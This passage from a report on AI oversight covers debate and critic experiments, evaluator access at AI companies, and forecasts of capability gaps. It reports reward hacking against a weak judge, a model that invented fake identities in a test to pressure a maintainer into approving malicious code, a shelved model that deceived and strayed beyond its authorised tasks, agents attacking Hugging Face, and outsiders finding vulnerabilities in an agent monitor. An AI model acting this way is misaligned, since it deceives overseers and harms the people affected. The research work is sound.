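The calculation treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues warn that errors could compound if the steps are not. The estimates for a gap of 400 points also go beyond the data. The models they tested had general scores from 1,103, for a small Meta model, to 1,377, for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a range of 274 points. The best AI models have since scored far above that range.

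### One adviser or two opponents

On most technical questions, a regulator hears from one well-informed party, the firm. People who use AI are in a similar position. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that they usually review one model's answer rather than a debate between two models. The paper cites three earlier experiments in which judges did worse with a single adviser, who had to defend a wrong answer half the time, than with two debaters.

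In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared these arrangements in five experiments that collected one judgment from each of 507 people. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar development in science or technology. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and lost interest. Some participants then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Others questioned a single copy, which defended one of the two statements whether or not it was true. Participants then chose again.

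The main result comes from 92 people who read a debate. Before it, 38 of them (41.3 per cent) had the right answer, and afterwards 53 did (57.6 per cent). Nineteen people moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved the other way. They were not guessing at random, because about half of the 38 who started with the right answer would then have ended with the wrong one. Still, 53 correct answers is only seven more than random guessing would give on average.

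Among the 80 people with a single adviser, the number with the right answer fell from 41 to 39. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger rise than among those who read a debate. This rise in confidence may be the study's most worrying result for a regulator, since a confident official has less reason to keep asking questions.

Comparing the two results directly makes the difference between debate and a single adviser look better supported than it is. The groups started at different levels, and with so few people, the nine-percentage-point difference in their final scores could easily be due to chance. The evidence that debate corrected more people than it misled is stronger.

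Carro and colleagues also treated individual answers as votes in three-person panels. The panels' accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent after the debate, or from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when the votes of more confident members counted for more. In the experiment where people then discussed the debate with each other, the discussion did not improve accuracy. For an agency, this suggests asking several officials to decide separately before they meet.

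Weaker AI judges gained much less. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop may be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data already, so the better judges had little to learn from a debate, while the worst could still be persuaded to abandon correct answers.

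Larger panels of AI judges did no better than small ones. When every judge was a copy of the same model, a minority with the correct answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. The wrong minority yielded more often when the panel combined different models. A regulator that ran a thousand copies of one AI might therefore get little more than one increasingly confident opinion.

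Human judges' gains also depend on how the debaters argue. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Changes in one side's style of argument moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

### What a judge needs in order to benefit from a critic

Debate helps some AI judges, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates which ones. In the experiments, an AI solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defends its answer. A second copy of the model acts as critic and says whether it agrees. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The researchers compared these verdicts with those the same judge gave when it saw only the defence.

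The critic raised the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairs of models tested, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

The successful pairs differed from the others in that the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge had done its own checking in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 31 per cent when it had one. It treated the critic's objection as testimony to be summarised. An official makes the same mistake by reporting that the firm says one thing and an outside expert says another, without checking either claim.

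Criticism helped a judge that could not solve most of the problems itself, which is encouraging for regulators. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent of the visual puzzles on its own, while the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers it judged, solved 62.5 per cent. The critic raised Flash's score as a judge by 14 points.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. A regulator with the same results would refuse more unsafe products without blocking many more safe ones. It would not need a long hearing either, because rounds of rebuttal after the first written critique added no measurable benefit.

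Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The critic always had the same ability as the AI it criticised, but under premise 4, the regulator has no such critic. A more relevant critic would be stronger than the officials but weaker than the firm's AI. The first condition allows for this, since it requires only that the critic be better than the judge, but the study did not test one.

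Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, doubt that the advisers should be opponents. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In a debate, each model had to defend its first answer. In the collaborative version, the two models looked for exactly where they differed, and either could change its answer. A much weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer.

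| Who or what produced the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| The judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| The judge after separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| The judge after the models tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| The better of the two advisers alone | 64.6% |

After a debate, the judge did about as well as if it had picked one of the two advisers at random, which is similar to the 51.7 per cent that Engels and colleagues estimated. Collaboration did much better, but the judge contributed almost nothing to that result, because the advisers nearly always ended in agreement and the judge accepted what they agreed on in at least 99.5 per cent of those cases. A regulator that knew which adviser was better and followed it would have done slightly better than collaboration did.

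Collaboration did not always have the advantage. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, separate advice led to more correct answers, and stronger judges did slightly better with debate. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both advisers honestly seek the truth. Two firms with a common interest in hiding a hazard, as 3M and DuPont had with PFOA, could easily resolve their disagreements, and a regulator that accepted whatever they agreed on would learn nothing from having two sources.

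### Training an AI against a weak judge

In all the studies so far, researchers told existing models to argue. A firm could go further and train its AI on the regulator's past decisions until it became good at winning approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a similar process at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini model by rewarding it whenever a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. The judge did not see the true answers and stayed the same throughout training.

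At first the model got better at mathematics. Then its share of correct answers fell while the judge's approval kept rising, because the model was learning to get the judge's approval instead of solving the problems. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Kenton and colleagues could detect it because they had the correct answers. A regulator that knew only its own approval rate would have seen steady improvement.

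They then trained a critic alongside the model and rewarded it for persuading the judge that answers were wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, about 45 per cent of the way to the 77.3 per cent it reached when trained on the true answers. That gain is small, but the lasting accuracy matters more, because someone without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training before accuracy declines.

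In early trials, the critic soon won almost every dispute, even when the answer was correct, because long criticisms impressed the judge too easily. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction the critic would normally learn to exploit the judge. But the limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Regulators who hear from a firm and its rivals face a similar choice, since short submissions are harder to pad but may leave out important information.

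When the researchers weakened the judge further, it became unreliable sooner. Letting the model reply to the critic restored some of the lost reliability. The extra reply had shown no advantage with the normal judge, which fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that one critique is usually enough. A regulator might therefore need longer exchanges as it falls further behind, although this experiment tested only two strengths of judge.

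The judge in this experiment could solve about 67 per cent of the problems unaided, so it was never far behind the model it judged, and both came from the same family of models. Kenton and colleagues caution that a gap between people and superhuman AI could produce different kinds of failure. They add that companies may in practice use each generation of AI to judge the next, which is closer to their experiment. That arrangement would suit an AI company supervising its own products, but a regulator would need access to the previous generation to use it.

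### Judges without a regulator's powers

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge, so these studies use mathematics problems, puzzles, programs that tests can check, and facts from reference works. The regulatory questions that most need a capable judge, such as whether a company is misusing its AI, have no known answers to score against. Judges may do worse on these questions because they have less to check. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise where there is no objective answer.

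The gaps were also small compared with the one described in the argument about superintelligence. No experiment can yet test a person against a superintelligent AI, because none exists. Extending the results that far means guessing whether the trend continues, levels off or breaks. Depending on which happens, the formula used by Engels and colleagues gives a regulator that succeeds anywhere from a third of the time to once in ten thousand attempts.

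In one respect, the experiments probably make oversight look harder than it is, because the judges had none of a regulator's legal powers. They could not demand a document, order a new test, refuse a licence or punish a lie. Past regulators relied heavily on such powers to catch up with firms, as they did with Volkswagen. A judge who must decide from a transcript in 15 minutes is in a much weaker position than an agency that can withhold approval until it is satisfied.

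In other respects the experiments make oversight look easier. Nobody's career depended on the verdict, and no company stood to lose a product. The judges also received a fair selection of arguments, since the researchers ran the debates and set the rules. A firm with billions of dollars at stake would choose its own evidence, could have its AI draft thousands of versions of a submission, and would send the regulator the one most likely to succeed.

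## What governments and outside assessors can see of AI companies in 2026

No regulator has yet faced a firm with a superintelligent AI. But AI companies already know far more about their most advanced models than any government does, and a future gap would grow from this one. Public bodies have some legal powers over these companies but often cannot see inside them. In 2026 a few private organisations, which have no legal powers, have seen much more because companies invited them in.

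### What public agencies have to work with

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department, is the American agency that tests advanced AI. It receives $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. That is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, so the British budget must be roughly $80 million.

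Some private sums are far larger than the American government's annual funding for CAISSI. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That equals seven years of CAISSI's funding, though METR may also spread the money over several years. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of AI models. That would have been a one-time purchase, but the price equals 500 years of CAISSI's funding and would have bought the kind of expertise an overseer needs.

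CAISSI has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the agency's parent institute now fills in. The agency has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies the agency examines, had asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

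Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a similar account from The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to its science and cyber directors. Critics fear politicians could alter or mute the agency's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both accounts rely on anonymous officials, but the vacant post and the missing reports are on the public record.

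CAISSI's budget is a poor guide to how much it has learned from the companies. It may know a great deal that it hasn't published, and outsiders have no good way to find out. By contrast, the American road safety agency publishes the results of its crash tests, so anyone can judge how well it understands cars.

A better-funded government agency, such as the British institute, can evidently run tests demanding enough to bring out deceptive behaviour in AI models. Anthropic disclosed that in one of the institute's tests, its model Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

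European agencies also rely on outside experts. METR is a partner of the British institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. It has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Qualified people are probably scarce if one small organisation both advises governments and examines the companies they oversee. That fits the earlier evidence that the American government is short of AI experts, partly because its pay is uncompetitive.

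The knowledge gap already exists without superintelligence, and it is partly a result of ordinary politics. Congress chose to give CAISI $10 million and could choose to give it a hundred times as much. Today's gap is therefore not entirely an early sign of one that no budget could fix.

### Models that never leave the company

More money alone would not let an agency see the models that a company uses only in-house. These can be riskier than the public versions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and companies often use for research. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which an ordinary customer's chatbot cannot do.

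A product on the market leaves evidence that the company does not control. Customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors take it apart. The West Virginia team could expose Volkswagen because it was able to get the cars and drive them. Nobody outside an AI company can test a model in this way if the company has not released it.

The law can make this worse if its requirements are circular. Suppose a law covers internal models once a company uses them extensively. To show that the law covers a particular model, a regulator needs to know how many employees use it and for what. The company holds those records, and the regulator can demand them only if the law already applies.

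Three laws in force or signed by January 2026 require companies to report some things without being asked, so regulators don't always need to know what to ask for.

| Law | Does it cover internal models? | What a company must provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on a model, which the company owes only once it puts the model on the market |
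| California's SB 53 | Yes, but with key terms such as "extensively" undefined | Quarterly summaries on internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | The underlying test data, and any independent check |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms | Quarterly summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and registration as a developer | The underlying test data, any independent check, and protection for whistleblowers |

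A proposed federal law would let officials request a company's code and models, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

The reports also arrive at intervals, while a company can retrain an internal model on its own data or connect it to other systems at any time. A regulator can reasonably ask for a new assessment when a company releases a public product, but these internal changes have no release date. Under the European rules, the company itself decides which changes are large enough to matter.

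Regulators in some other industries get access much earlier. American nuclear inspectors work inside power plants and see monitoring data as it comes in, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before the trials begin. Legislators could require something similar of AI companies. Under current state laws, regulators get a summary that the company wrote and nobody outside it has checked. In 2026, an outside organisation compared the public and private versions of one company's report, which showed how much such a summary can leave out.

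### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models. They cover how much AI is speeding up the company's research, among other subjects, because a company whose AI helps build better AI might improve it faster than anyone could make it safe. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on this and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought the results were poor evidence of the overall risk.

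The next report, in August, was 186 pages long. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version that METR also received. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

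The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, and also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. This was purely an information gap, and one more sentence in the public report would have closed most of it. No reader without the private version could have known that the sentence was missing.

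METR was by then working inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free. The access was better than METR had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

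On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It said it wanted to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions. It compared the six to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. Most of the autumn assessment preceded the announcement, so its results are only a partial test of the new arrangement.

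METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. The main published evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark results into one score per model. METR compared how fast these scores rose before and after October 2025.

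| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same models, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it |

The range is wide because small choices in the analysis change the result a lot, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger than it is.

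METR was confident that the company had not simply started adding computing power faster. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave those answers little weight. An employee who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait for a long training run, and the experiment may lead nowhere.

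Readers cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to explain where the redactions mattered, and it listed the kinds of evidence removed, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

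METR therefore narrowed its own knowledge gap with Anthropic, but the public learned only METR's conclusion and part of its reasoning. An official who had only the published report would know no more than the public. If the official had to justify a decision in court, METR's conclusion might be most of the available evidence.

Anthropic did not fully understand the evidence either. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. As with the dangers of PFOA, outsiders could easily think the company was keeping the answer secret when it didn't know either.

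METR is in a weaker position than bank examiners because it needs Anthropic's permission to return, whereas a bank cannot turn its examiners away. During the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

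Companies have a reason to be careful about giving outsiders access, because thieves could steal a company's secrets from any outsider who holds them. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. In early November, after the assessment, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the company had already met it, based on the published report and the wording of the policy (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).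 On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

The change came five days after METR's report, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the report caused it. A small team with good access may have influenced what a very large company told its investors, even though the team had no power to compel the company.

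If the estimate is right, a regulator who relies on a three-month-old report is now as far behind as one who relied on a six-month-old report at the earlier pace. The quarterly summaries that the state laws require would therefore leave officials further behind, even if companies wrote them promptly and honestly.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The promise followed alarm over an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

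Strictly defined, an embedded assessor has employee-like access. OpenAI uses the term more loosely, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit's access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
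| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, a handful of models, no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

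Each assessor can see things the public cannot. Transluce may read the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and METR may examine versions of a model saved at different points in training. METR can also decide what to search for, which matters when an overseer does not know in advance where the problem is. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Volkswagen's regulators had nothing like this, and did not know which questions the company had decided not to answer.

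Most of the restrictions are on access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the staff's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

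These rules could block the kind of evidence that mattered in past cases. Regulators finally got an explanation from Volkswagen when an employee departed from an approved script. An OpenAI employee who wanted to speak up would have to approach Apollo with OpenAI's knowledge or take the greater risk of going to the press or the government. Talking with employees also helps assessors who don't suspect anything in particular, because employees can point out what the assessors have failed to ask about.

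OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments and said it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors may ask to speak to people not on the list. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the details are not final. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

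The rule on internal models leaves the largest gap. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but it may publish results only about released models. The full findings will go to a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee's independence from the company's managers could be useful, but it is not a regulator. A regulator who wanted the findings would need to know they exist and have the power to demand them, so an internal model can remain hidden from regulators even after an outsider has examined it.

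### How well companies understand their own models

AI companies currently know less about their own models than the argument about superintelligence implies, because they train models instead of designing each behaviour, and often discover what a model does by testing it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

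Volkswagen's engineers knew their software was deceptive because they had written it that way. OpenAI presumably did not want a deceptive model, and it planned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before the tests gave it a reason to stop. A court that demanded every email about the model's design might find no decision to make it deceptive, because nobody had made one. The test results, and perhaps the model itself, would be the useful evidence.

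If a company learns about its model by testing it, an outsider with the same access can run similar tests and learn similar things. The company still has more time and computing power and knows more about how the model was trained, but unlike a carmaker, it has no complete blueprint of its product to withhold.

Outsiders have also found problems that companies had missed. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this. Earlier in the year, one METR employee did the same at Anthropic for three weeks and also found new weaknesses. In both cases, the outsiders were able to interpret what they saw once the company gave them access.

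These exercises weaken the claim that an expertise gap already prevents oversight of AI companies. They do not show that officials could do as well, since METR's staff are the kind of specialists agencies struggle to hire. They also cannot show how much the outsiders missed.

The argument also assumes that the AI is obedient, and GPT-6.1 Astra does not fit that assumption either. It has trouble staying within its authorised tasks, so OpenAI could not rely on it to keep the company's secrets or carry out a plan against a regulator. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company had far more evidence than anyone outside it about whether the new model still had the old one's faults.

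### Cryptography, where governments used to be ahead

In all these examples, the industry is young and agencies have little experience with it. Cryptography, the study of secret codes and digital signatures, is a harder test, because for decades some governments knew more about it than anyone else.

The best example is public-key cryptography, which protects most internet traffic. Older codes required both sides to share a secret key in advance. With a public-key method, a person can publish one key that anyone may use to lock a message, and keep private a second key that unlocks it. James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that such a method was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a related one soon afterwards, but GCHQ kept all of this work secret.

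Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, without knowing of the British work. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially Cocks's method the following year. GCHQ kept its work secret for more than twenty years, until 1997, but its lead lasted about six years for the general idea and four for the method.

That lead ended when other people worked out the same mathematics, which anyone with enough skill can do without seeing the secret files. None of the corporate cases ended this way, and it took no leaked document or crash. Outsiders can repeat a discovery, but nobody could have deduced from first principles what DuPont had measured in its workers' blood.

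By 2026 AI companies were finding weaknesses in cryptography, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the United States government about the ones they found. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026).

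The companies answered publicly on 5 December in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. They did not announce a pause, but they said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Most likely, private companies had moved ahead of one of the world's most expert agencies in a field where it had worked for decades. If so, this is stronger evidence for the argument than anything about CAISI, because a $10 million budget or a shortage of mathematicians can't explain the NSA's position. The gap also involved more than missing facts, since the companies had an AI that could produce new results. The agency apparently wanted a say in how they used it.

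But the NSA may already have known about some of the weaknesses. An agency that was secretly using a weakness would also want others to stop looking for it, and the British example shows that such an agency can keep a discovery secret for decades. Outsiders cannot tell from the request alone whether the weaknesses were new to the NSA or it was surprised only that the companies had found them.

The companies also did not try to keep their lead. They told the government, and the NSA's mathematicians could presumably understand what they heard. A claimed weakness in a code is unusually easy for an expert to check, since the finder can demonstrate it. Even if finding the weakness takes an extraordinary AI, experts may be able to understand it afterwards, much as with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

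The companies had good reasons to speak up. They depend on the same cryptography as everyone else and would share the blame if criminals used one of their models to break it. Rivals might also make the same discoveries. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because no one can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

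A company is much less likely to disclose a discovery that is profitable only while it stays secret, as with Volkswagen's software or the cheap solvent in the earlier example. The NSA learned about weaknesses that the companies wanted it to know about. If the companies had also found something they preferred to keep secret, the public record would look the same.

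## Whether an AI company's lead over its regulator would keep growing

A company that has overtaken an agency as expert as the NSA could still lose its lead. Whether the lead lasts or grows depends on how fast AI improves and on the *capability lag*, the time between a firm getting an AI capability and its regulator getting the same one.

### What the same delay is worth at different speeds

Suppose a firm's AI doubles in capability every *T* months, and the regulator always has what the firm had *L* months ago. The firm has then made *L*/*T* doublings that the regulator has not, so it is ahead by a factor of

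2^(*L*/*T*)

| Regulator's lag | AI doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |

If *T* and *L* stay the same, so does the factor. A regulator six months behind a firm whose AI doubles in capability every six months always has half the firm's capability, though the absolute difference between them also doubles every six months. The ratio is probably the better guide for oversight. In the contests that Engels and colleagues studied, the overseer's chance of success depends on the gap between two Elo scores. If each doubling of capability adds the same number of points, that chance stays the same as long as the ratio does.

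The ratio grows only if progress speeds up or the regulator's lag lengthens. Because it depends only on the doublings in the last *L* months, a burst of fast progress widens the lead temporarily. Suppose the regulator is always six months behind. The firm's AI doubles every six months at first, then every month for half a year, then every six months again.

| Months since the burst began | Firm's lead |
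|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 3 | 11 times |
| 6 | 64 times |
| 9 | 11 times |
| 12 | 2 times |

By month 12 the regulator has gone through the burst too and is again one doubling behind the firm. But for about six months the firm was ahead by a factor of more than 10, and it might have used that time to stop the regulator from catching up.

A constant lag also limits how long some deceptions can last. After six months, the regulator could re-examine a submission with an AI as capable as the one that wrote it. That would worry a firm whose scheme takes years to pay off, as Volkswagen's did, more than one that can profit within six months.

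These calculations require a unit of capability, and nobody has agreed on one. Forecasters often use task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that an AI completes in about half of its attempts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this measure serviceable but see huge weaknesses in it. For example, it is unclear what task length an AI must reach before it could replace a company's programmers.

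The same lead can look different on another scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In early 2026, the best freely downloadable models trailed the best private ones on this index by an average of 8 points. If both groups kept gaining points at the same steady rate, the lead would stay at 8 points, even if the difference in task length kept doubling. Measured by exam scores, the lead would disappear as both groups approached full marks.

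Measuring the lag in months avoids part of this problem, because rescaling a test does not change the date on which a model reached a given result. But the lag still depends on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, so using one fixed set to track the gap over the years is a mistake.

### Why a few months could become decisive

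The best-known argument that the lead would widen comes from Ajeya Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. Cotra argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will mean a much larger difference in capability. A company three months ahead would have AI 1.4 times as capable as its competitor's if capability doubles every six months, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. She thinks there is a good chance that whichever company is ahead when AI matches human AI researchers will quickly build AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

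She thinks this would be decisive because people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Auditors, for example, may need AI to detect fraud that other AI systems commit too fast and too subtly for people to follow. If one company's AI outclassed all the others, only that AI could provide this protection, and the public might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The company's regulator would likewise have to rely on the company's AI to guard against that same AI.

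Cotra says the details depend heavily on how fast progress becomes. A large ratio is also not enough to establish her conclusion, because a company with a 64-fold lead in task length still could not get a false proof past a sound checker, and it might gain little in any contest where skill levels off. The argument is strongest for open-ended work, such as finding security flaws or inventing new kinds of fraud, where nobody has found a point at which more capability stops helping.

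### Evidence that progress is speeding up

METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before has already changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use it to calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. If a firm's AI used to double every six months, that speed-up would cut the doubling time to about three and a half months. The firm's lead over a regulator six months behind would grow from a factor of 2 to about 3.2.

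Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, tried several ways of predicting when AI could replace the best human AI researchers. Replacing them means that a company would rather have the AI alone than those researchers without any AI.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
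| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
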